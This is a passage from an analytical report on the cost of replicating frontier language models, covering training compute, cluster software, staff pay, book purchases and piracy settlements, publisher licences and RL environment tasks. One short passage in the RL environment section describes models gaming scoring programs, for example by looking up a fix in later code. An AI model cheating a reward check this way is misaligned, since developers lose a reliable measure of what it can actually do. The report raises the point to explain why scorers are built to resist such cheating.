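All these ratios are higher than the multipliers of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues applied to GPT-4's final training run to estimate the computing for its full development. They were estimating the computing for a single model, while a company's accounts also include research for later models and abandoned ideas. The company ratios are therefore better for judging what it costs to remain competitive than for estimating the cost of one model.

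Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula from the previous section. Companies pay for a model's computing some months before they release it, so the researchers compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, these were the models released in calendar year 2025. If a company's spending triples in a year, moving a 12-month window one quarter later increases the spending it covers by about 30%.

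Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation to quantify their uncertainty. It picks a utilisation, a chip price and any undisclosed FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges, calculates the share, and repeats this 50,000 times. Each round uses the same utilisation and price for every model, because they treat these as market conditions. Errors in them therefore don't cancel out across models, which keeps the resulting ranges wide.

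The choice between the two ranges given for utilisation in reinforcement learning could also affect the result. The geometric midpoint is 10% for one range and about 3% for the other, so the choice changes the estimated cost of that stage by a factor of about three. Using the lower figure would make final runs more expensive and raise their share, especially for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

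MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's median estimate for that model is $18 million, more than half of the $32 million for all of MiniMax's final runs. They think this is reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially.

Without the Hailuo family, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total. Even so, the evidence that MiniMax divides its spending differently from OpenAI is weak.

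OpenAI's estimated total of roughly $500 million for final training runs also comes mostly from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. Epoch AI estimated the cluster size partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

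The $5 billion total is also partly a guess. Press reports, based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8%. If it didn't spread the cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. None of these corrections would bring final runs close to half of the total.

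Z.ai's share is probably too high. The $216 million covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, but Z.ai also had its own machines. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that computing hardware was among the largest purchases by Z.ai (also called Zhipu) in 2022 and 2023. By 2025, its five biggest suppliers were all cloud companies. The estimate for final runs includes computing on both rented and owned chips, while the total leaves out the owned ones, which inflates the share. If Z.ai's own hardware supplied computing worth $50 million, the share would be 10%. This problem doesn't affect MiniMax's share, because MiniMax has no training clusters of its own.

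### Why shares of spending are not shares of FLOP

A dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final training run. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for research sit idle more often, between runs, after failed jobs and while engineers look for bugs.

If final runs achieve 35% utilisation and experiments 20%, OpenAI's final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 16% of the FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in utilisation but wrongly conclude that development would account for an even larger share if measured in FLOP. Lower utilisation means that experiments perform fewer FLOP for the same money.

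Chips also sit idle during final runs. In reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, some chips generated attempts at tasks while others updated the model. The chips updating the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts, even after a lot of engineering work to speed up generation.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic, a much larger developer, made its accounts public in October 2026 when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers.

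Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's Claude models cost at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, the same calculation left at least $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion, or 52%, for these purposes.

This doesn't show what share of the $5.93 billion went to Anthropic's final runs. The total includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which may be a large item. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Anthropic also manages its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Denain and Wu estimated MiniMax's final runs separately, but outsiders can't do this for Anthropic without knowing the size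 of the Claude models or the amount of text they learned from. The accounts are consistent with final runs that cost $0.6 billion in those six months (about 10% of the total) and with final runs that cost $3 billion (about half).

Anthropic spent roughly $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to an amended filing reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That means it spent more in the third quarter than in the whole first half, partly because it paid higher prices. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates. Even a full breakdown of third-quarter spending would therefore be a poor guide to how Anthropic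 divided its chips.

### Which experiments a follower can skip

The published records don't sort experiments by whether a follower could skip them, but the purpose of each kind makes a rough classification possible.

| Experiment | Does the architecture settle it? | Do the recipe and data settle it? | What makes it necessary again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing layouts of the network | Yes | Yes | A change to the design |
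| Choosing settings such as the learning rate | No | Yes | A different model size or different data |
| Fitting scaling laws | No | Yes | A different model size or different data |
| Comparing data mixtures | No | Yes | Different text |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Yes, if the release includes it | New subjects or languages |
| Designing rewards for reinforcement learning | No | Yes | New tasks |
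| Rehearsing on the cluster | No | No | Every new cluster |

Knowing the architecture in advance removes only part of the development work. A follower can skip the search for a layout and any full-scale models that failed because of their layouts. For Olmo 3, almost all layout tests would fall under pre-training, where development took 2.79 million chip-hours, or 41% of all development. The actual reduction would be smaller because that figure also includes work on other training settings.

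A follower who had only the architecture and searched as thoroughly as Ai2 would therefore need at least 4 million chip-hours of experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, these would cost about $8 million, nearly three times as much as the final runs.

Having both the recipe and the data removes nearly all of this work, provided the follower builds the same model on similar machines. New hardware brings some of it back. The follower has to check that the training program runs at a reasonable speed and that the loss falls as it did in the original run. Different number formats can require more tests. A follower whose chips don't support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3 would have to use a slower 16-bit format, or find another 8-bit method and test whether it works.

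Changing the training data means repeating much more of the experimental work. A government that wants a version of Olmo 3 in its own language could keep the architecture and most of the settings, but Ai2's data mixture would no longer apply. Repeating all of Ai2's development work on mid-training and data mixing would take another 2.4 million chip-hours, or $4.8 million, compared with $3.0 million for the final runs. The government could spend much less if it accepted a somewhat worse model, because each round of tests usually improves the model less than the one before.

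## Engineers and the software that runs the cluster

A developer copying a known design can skip most of the experiments, but it still needs engineers to write and maintain the program that trains the model on its own machines. A published architecture specifies the calculations but not which chip does which part, in what order, or what happens when a chip breaks. Nvidia, Meta and others publish free libraries that provide much of the basic software for training on many chips. Engineers still have to adapt these libraries to a particular model, chip and network.

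### Dividing a model among thousands of chips

Llama 3.1 405B is too big to train on any single chip. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 16 bytes of memory during training: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the change it needs), and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages used to calculate the updates. For 405 billion parameters, that is about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 81 chips just to store these numbers, with no room left for the intermediate results of the arithmetic.

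Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups average their gradients after each batch. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer. This requires the chips to exchange results constantly, so engineers usually keep it within one server, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the program also has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results.

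Each method wastes some time. In a pipeline, the last chips wait for the first piece of work to arrive, and the first chips finish early. For a simple schedule with p stages and a batch cut into m pieces:

idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

In a pipeline with 16 stages, the chips are idle 32% of the time if each batch is split into 32 pieces, and 10% of the time if it is split into 128. Getting more pieces means either making them smaller, which uses each chip less efficiently, or making the batch larger, which can change how well the model learns. The best compromise depends on the chips' memory and the speed of the network, so a follower with a different cluster has to find it again.

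Each chip also needs fast low-level programs, called kernels. Chips can often do arithmetic faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so engineers merge several operations into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. DeepSeek's 8-bit training required kernels that also rescale the numbers, because 8 bits cover a narrow range. Kernels for one manufacturer's chips generally don't run on another's.

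The remaining software gets less attention but can still ruin a run. The data loader has to deliver text fast enough to keep the chips busy and resume at exactly the right place after a restart. An evaluation system tests snapshots of the model so the team finds out within days if something has gone wrong. Reinforcement learning needs another system to run the model's attempts in isolation, score them and pass the results to the chips that update the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies will probably have to build this last system themselves even if they train on a stronger model's outputs.

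### What a drop in utilisation costs

Utilisation is a good summary of how well this software works. An example is the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the section on final runs, with the same chips at $2 an hour.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 351 million | $702 million | 146 days |
| 30% | 468 million | $936 million | 195 days |

A drop from 40% to 30% raises the cost by a third, or $234 million, and adds seven weeks. That money would pay 100 engineers $500,000 a year each for more than four and a half years.

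The same drop would have added only about $0.9 million to the $2.75 million run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, less than the annual cost of two engineers. As runs get larger, the value of good cluster software grows much faster than the cost of writing it. A small developer can therefore reasonably accept inefficient software that would be far too expensive at the frontier.

### Why large clusters keep stopping

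In most large runs, every chip has to finish its share of a batch before any can start the next, so one fault can stop the whole cluster. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 every 26 minutes.

To limit the damage, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each fault. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

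interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between faults)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the 10,000-chip cluster should save about every 23 minutes. It would spend 4% of its time saving and another 4% repeating lost work. With the same software, the 100,000-chip cluster should save every 7 minutes and would lose about 28% of its time in total, not counting the time needed to find and replace broken machines. Cutting the save time to five seconds would reduce the loss to about 8%. Engineers can get close to this by copying the checkpoint to nearby memory first and moving it to permanent storage while training continues.

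Monitoring software also has to look for faults that don't stop the training run. A slow chip holds up all the others, and a chip that makes arithmetic errors can spoil the model without triggering an alarm. Most of the expense comes from lost time rather than broken equipment. Cottier and colleagues left hardware failures out of their depreciation estimates because the effect seemed small compared with that of newer chips being released.

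### Records of real runs

Meta published a logbook of its work on OPT-175B, its 2022 attempt to replicate GPT-3. Machines failed repeatedly, and the loss rose sharply several times when it should have been falling. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and restarted with a lower learning rate, and they changed other settings partway through. They had GPT-3's published architecture and main training settings from the start, but they still had to learn during the run how to keep their own model stable.

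Llama 3.1 405B was a much larger run two years later. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults, and reports that automation handled nearly all of them. Meta had written software beforehand that did most of the restarting. A follower would need equivalent software before its first large run, or people on call day and night. The comparison slightly overstates the software's benefit, because Meta also had two more years of experience by then.

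Ai2 needed only about a thousand chips to train Olmo 3 in 2025, but it also lost time to unstable machines. The long waits during reinforcement learning came instead from dividing the cluster between generating attempts and training on them, which pre-training doesn't require. Even a team with excellent pre-training software would have had this problem when it started reinforcement learning.

### How much of the bill goes to staff

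Estimates of labour's share of the cost range from about a tenth to about half. The highest come from Cottier and colleagues, who put it at 29% to 49% for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For three of these models, their median guess was that a listed contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the project. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, which at that median would equal about 57 full-time people.

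The top of the range, which comes from Gemini Ultra, is the least reliable part. The researchers assumed that 428 of the model's 941 contributors spent only about 1% of their time on it, but they think their staff estimate may still be too high. Google also used its own chips, which made the hardware unusually cheap and so raised the share of the cost that went to everything else.

Using company accounts, Epoch AI put compute at 70% of all spending at Anthropic in 2025, 62% at Z.ai in the first half of that year and 57% at MiniMax in the first three quarters. Staff accounted for 23% at Z.ai and 15% at MiniMax.

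Epoch AI took the Anthropic figure from press reports, and the figure in the prospectus, published since, is lower. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, or 58%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Those expenses include a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Without the settlement, the share would be 66%.

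The prospectus also makes it possible to separate out staff costs for 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives personnel costs of $1.711 billion for the third quarter and $4.8 billion for the first nine months. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $10 billion for the third quarter. Total operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

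| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Other | Staff as a share of staff plus research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 57% | 15% | 27% | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 62% | 23% | 15% | 28% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 53% | 18% | 29% | at most 34% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 57% | 10% | 33% | not disclosed |

Cottier and colleagues divided staff costs by the cost of developing a model, while a company's total also covers serving customers, marketing and legal bills. The last column removes much of the disagreement by comparing staff costs with research compute alone, which gives 25% to 34% and overlaps with their range. The match is imperfect because company figures include salespeople and administrators, whom Cottier and colleagues left out.

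The price of computing accounts for some of the remaining gap. Cottier and colleagues used amortised hardware costs, which are about half the cloud price on average. Companies that rent also pay the supplier's margin. If computing for the four older models had cost twice as much, their staff shares would have been about 17% to 32%.

Excluding equity makes an even bigger difference, lowering Cottier and colleagues' range to roughly 20% to 33%. At Anthropic, stock made up $2.2 billion of about $3.1 billion in personnel costs in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Excluding that stock would lower the 34% in the table to 13%.

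The accounts also leave out a lot of stock pay. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had recorded no expense for its restricted stock units, which promised shares if the company went public. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* puts the charge at $8.2 billion on the day of the share sale, with another $24.1 billion over about two years. Adding the $8.2 billion to the first nine months of 2026 would raise the staff share of all spending from 14% to about 30%, although some of that stock was for work in earlier years.

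The estimates cover different years, and the personnel share can change quickly. At Anthropic it fell from 18% to 10% within a few months of 2026, because compute spending in the third quarter exceeded that of the entire first half while personnel costs fell slightly. Cottier and colleagues found little change between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but warned against projecting their shares onto later models.

The most useful of these figures for a follower's budget is staff's share of combined spending on staff and research compute. A quarter to a third is a reasonable starting point, though it would be too low for a small project, which needs many of the same specialists but buys far fewer chips.

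### Pay at American and Chinese companies

Personnel costs at Anthropic averaged about $322,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $1.3 million. Stock accounted for nearly two-thirds of that. The rest, which includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $460,000 a year. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of $330,000 with equity included, so their method would give much higher labour costs at Anthropic's current rates.

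Salaries alone are closer to the older assumption. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* relays figures from American visa filings in 2025, which show salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 at Anthropic.

Chinese companies pay less. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Employing a hundred of them for two years would cost about $70 million at the American companies and $20 million to $40 million at DeepSeek. The difference in total staff costs is much larger, because the American companies also employ more people. Anthropic spent $489 million on personnel in the third quarter of 2025, while MiniMax spent $48 million in the first three quarters of that year.

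Engineers are paid less in China, so a follower there can hire several for the price of one in San Francisco, if it can find people with the right experience. Labour still isn't a small part of Chinese companies' costs, because they also buy much less computing.

Equity also lets a start-up pay its staff without spending cash it doesn't yet have. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion by the end of September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Most of those gains never appeared as an expense, because accountants value options when the company grants them. A government laboratory has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay more in cash or recruit people who care less about money.

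### Whether AI agents make the engineering cheap

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. By September the share was above 90%. Rai adds in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

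The amount of code is a poor measure of engineering work, because agents may write a long program where a person would write a short one, and someone still has to check it. Hiring is more informative. Anthropic probably knows better than any other developer how to use Claude, yet its headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, as Financial Express reports, and its quarterly personnel costs rose 3.5-fold. Agents could still be saving a lot of labour on each task if the company has found far more work worth doing.

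Agents also cost money. Rai reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly payroll excluding stock, which averaged roughly $150 million in the first half of the year. Anthropic's real cost was much lower. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving, and at that rate $150 million of usage would cost it about $22 million. A follower that used agents would shift part of its labour spending to computing, and would have to pay the customer price or use a weaker model of its own.

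Agents do best where they can check their own work. A July 2026 account of porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, describes agents porting 535,496 lines in 11 days, which would be an enormous job for a human team. A port suits agents because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do, and the agents can run both and compare the results.

Training software is harder to check. A mistake in how it averages gradients may not crash anything and may only leave the model slightly worse after weeks of training. Some faults appear only on thousands of chips. An hour on 100,000 chips costs $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so an agent can't try hundreds of versions as it might on a laptop. Agents should therefore save the most on kernels, data loaders and evaluation code, which engineers can test on a few machines, and the least on getting a full cluster to run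 reliably.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that longer tasks still need supervision. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The savings could still be large, since an engineer who steps in only once may save most of a day, but a follower needs people who can tell when an agent has gone wrong.

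The *Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested re-implementation more directly. Its 19 tasks come from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each task, an agent receives the training program behind one record and tries to match the next record, sometimes with hints that range from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. The agents struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints.

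Those agents used models that are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do much better. The result is still a useful warning because the conditions were so favourable. The model they worked on was small, the starting program already worked, and a successful method was known to exist. A follower building at frontier scale from only a published architecture has neither a small model nor a working program to start from.

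Even if engineering were free, most of the cost would remain. In the invented example from the first section, the newcomer's total would fall from $279 million to $179 million if it rents its chips, and from $659 million to $559 million if it buys them.

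## Collecting and buying data

A builder who knows DeepSeek-V3's full architecture still has to find 14.8 trillion tokens to train the network on. Having the weights doesn't help much, because nobody can recover more than fragments of the training text from them. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) points out that most developers disclose only the size of their training data. Secrecy protects their advantage over competitors and probably makes it harder for copyright holders to sue.

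Nearly all of this data, by volume, is web text, which costs very little. Most of the money seems to go to a much smaller amount of material that people are paid to write.

### Crawling, storing and filtering

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. A second builder doesn't need to run one, because the non-profit Common Crawl gives away its archive of web pages. Kandpal and Raffel say that developers have collected most of their training data in this way at almost no cost.

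Storage is cheap too. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 15 trillion tokens fill about 60 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, that costs $1,200 a month. Even if the raw pages took up a hundred times as much space, the bill would be only $120,000 a month.

Raw web pages are full of menus, advertisements and spam, and many appear thousands of times. To remove duplicates, a program computes a short fingerprint for each page and keeps only one of any set of pages whose fingerprints match or nearly match. Otherwise the developer would pay to train on the same text repeatedly, and the model would tend to memorise it. A small model then scores the remaining pages for quality.

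The formula for the cost of a final run also gives a rough price for this scoring. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 million parameters needs 2 × 10²² FLOP to score 100 trillion tokens. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that is about 16,000 chip-hours, or $32,000. Scoring with a model ten times as large would cost $320,000.

Finding out which data filters work costs much more than applying them, but the computing for those tests belongs under experiments, as does the computing for synthetic data. The data line should include only the remaining costs, which for web text are mostly storage, the final filtering pass and any payments to the text's owners.

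### What it would cost to pay every writer

Web text is cheap because developers don't pay the people who wrote it. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of hiring people to write, from scratch, as much text as each model was trained on. They compared this with training costs estimated using Cottier and colleagues' method.

One estimate of the cost of paying people to write text is based on a worker who writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. This comes to $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. Both assumptions are deliberately low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time to think about what to type. The 15th edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, about 400 times the cost calculated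 this way.

Even so, for every model in the sample, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

If each token is counted as a whole word, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 8.2 billion hours to produce at 1,800 words an hour and cost $32 billion, or about 5,700 times the $5.6 million final run. At a more realistic three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio is about 4,300, which makes little difference to the argument.

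However, the ratio is a poor measure of the text's value because it also depends on how much the developer spent on training. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours for a similar amount of text, so its ratio would be only about 500 at the same $2 an hour.

Kandpal and Raffel accept that developers don't pay this price, since their argument is about what developers ought to pay. They also present the opposing view that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that an engineer who earns a promotion after reading a helpful blog post owes its author nothing.

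Whoever is right, the estimate is of little use as a budget. Anyone can copy a text once it exists, so a builder has no reason to pay for it to be written again. A builder who had to pay $32 billion would also use less text. Kandpal and Raffel cite research that found training on the same text four times does little harm to quality, so a quarter of the words might be nearly enough.

The estimate is more useful as a warning about how compulsory payment would affect competition. Even at these low wages, eight of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three would have owed more than their entire revenue.

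### Books, pirated and bought

Anthropic's acquisition of books is unusually well documented because a lawsuit made thousands of pages of its internal papers public. According to Le360's *Project Panama* (2026), the company first downloaded more than seven million copyrighted books from online piracy libraries and only later started buying books.

beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year on millions of printed books, then cut off their spines and scanned the pages. The Turkish outlet Harici reports that many came from second-hand dealers in batches of tens of thousands, and that the total cost and the number of books scanned are blacked out in the court papers.

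Round numbers that fit those descriptions are $50 million for 5 million books, or $10 to buy and scan each one. At 70,000 words each, the books would supply about 470 billion tokens, or 3% of the text DeepSeek-V3 learned from. Books therefore cost far more per token than web pages, and developers buy them for their quality.

The pirated copies cost much more. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, in Bartz v. Anthropic. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping the pirated books in a central library. Anthropic faced a trial with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars and settled for $1.5 billion. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright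 lawsuit* reports that another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers 482,460 works, according to a court filing quoted in MLex's *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026). That is about $3,100 per work, before lawyers' fees. *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, so the payment did not buy it copies of the books.

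In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, Georgia Institute of Technology professor Deven Desai said that books average about $20 each and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". At that price, one copy of every work in the settlement would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of what the company agreed to pay.

A follower's budget should therefore include the price of lawful copies but not the settlement, which resulted from a shortcut that a follower can avoid. The legal position could still change, because Alsup was a trial judge, some authors and publishers left the settlement to bring their own suits, and dozens of similar cases against other developers are pending.

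### What publishers sell

News publishers have increasingly chosen to sell licences. OpenAI had 18 licensing agreements by June 2026 and Meta had nine, according to The Irish Times' *Media lost its first two battles with Big Tech* (2026). Anthropic did not make its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, until November (Ehsan, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, 2026).

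Few of these deals have a public price. One of the largest known is Meta's agreement with News Corp, which Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* puts at up to $50 million a year for three years. The publisher People Inc. took in $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in one quarter of 2026 and named Meta as a significant contributor, but didn't say how much Meta paid.

Much of this money pays for the use of articles in answers rather than for training data. In a typical OpenAI agreement, the publisher lets ChatGPT draw on its articles when answering users, in return for attribution and links. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a less common part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A licence to quote current news in answers is a deployment cost.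 A follower who only wants to reproduce a model can do without it, but one who wants to sell a competing assistant probably needs it.

Publishers hope for a lot more. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* describes a scheme in which AI companies pay for access to many publishers at once. Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, estimates that such licensing could bring them 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would have paid $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion, compared with $8.95 billion for all its computing. The estimate is best read as the publishers' opening bid. Yahoo is the only licensee so far, and the collective won't say how much Yahoo pays.

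### Experts and the firms that supply them

Post-training needs material that the web doesn't supply in the right form. Developers need people to provide sample answers and ratings, and to write marking schemes for work that a program can't easily score. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of about $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation in 2023, before developers used doctors, lawyers and finance professionals as much as they do now.

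Developers rarely publish what they spend on collecting and buying data, but suppliers' revenue gives an idea of the total. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts revenue at more than $1.4 billion in 2024 for Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, and at close to $1 billion a year for its rival Surge. These analysts' estimates include sales to many customers. For comparison, OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

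Large developers can avoid the suppliers' margins by hiring the experts themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to do this and that xAI has recruited its own tutors from the start. A follower that needs experts in thirty subjects for three months would find this harder and probably have to pay the margins. MiniMax outsources its data labelling, according to ChinaTalk.

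### The price of RL environments

The cost of an RL environment includes both the place where the model works and the tasks it does there. The place might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to summarize a table of sales by region. A copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while each coding task often needs its own set-up.

Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers about prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few very complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. If these costs were spread over 200 tasks, the website copy would add $100 to the price of each task and the Slack copy would add $1,500.

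Suppose a builder commissions 10,000 tasks. For each one, an expert spends six hours writing the instructions, a solution and the scoring program, and a second expert spends two hours attempting the task without seeing the solution. At $100 an hour, a task costs $800 and the full set costs $8 million. At market prices, the set would cost between $2 million and $20 million.

| Final run | Cost of the run | 10,000 tasks as a share of that cost |
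|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | $2.75 million | 291% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | 143% |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | 1.6% |

A small developer would spend more on these tasks than on its final run, while the expense would be negligible for xAI. The number of tasks needed depends on the skills the model is meant to learn, and it doesn't fall in proportion to the model's size. Expert data is therefore a much bigger obstacle for builders of small models than you would guess from the frontier companies' budgets.

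The builder also has to pay for the model's attempts. Mechanize, a supplier of environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task, which would add $24 million for the full set. The company's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that saving money on the tasks themselves is therefore a mistake.

Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion, and it prices computing at what customers pay for Grok 4, $15 per million tokens. At that price, a 500,000-token attempt costs $7.50, and $2,400 pays for 320 attempts. The price is reasonable for a developer who could have sold the capacity, but a developer with spare chips pays only the cost of running the model. If that cost is 15% of the selling price, as Tom's Hardware's figures suggest for Anthropic, the computing costs $360 a task and $3.6 million for the set, less than half the cost of the tasks themselves.

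Some tasks are nearly free. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark whose tasks were produced automatically from 450,000 proposed changes to public software on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the pipeline ran the program's tests before and after the original programmer's fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and every failing test passed afterwards. After all the checks, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system in which language models write new environments for about $4 each.

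Developers still pay hundreds of dollars for a task because training on a bad one can make the model worse. A model may score well without doing the work, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the code, and training then reinforces the cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that making a scoring program hard to cheat took many rounds of checking. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty, because the model learns by comparing its attempts and learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. The interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

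Total spending is large but well below the cost of computing. Press reports in September 2025 said Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, environments would have cost less than a tenth as much as computing over a full year.

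### What a second builder gets free

A second builder can download more text than most projects need. Ai2 gives away the training text for Olmo 3. Other collections, such as Common Corpus and the Common Pile, contain only public-domain or permissively licensed text. Kandpal and Raffel put these at hundreds of billions to trillions of words each. They carry much less legal risk, but they cover very different subjects from ordinary web text, and researchers are still working out how to train good models on them. Prime Intellect runs an open hub where volunteers contribute environments for reinforcement learning.

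The follower has to buy the rest of the data itself. News Corp's licence to Meta doesn't cover anyone else, and Anthropic doesn't share the books it scanned. Expert answers and private environments are also unavailable unless the supplier kept the right to resell them. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a resold task that cost the pioneer $2,000 might cost the follower $400 to $500 if it doesn't need exclusivity.

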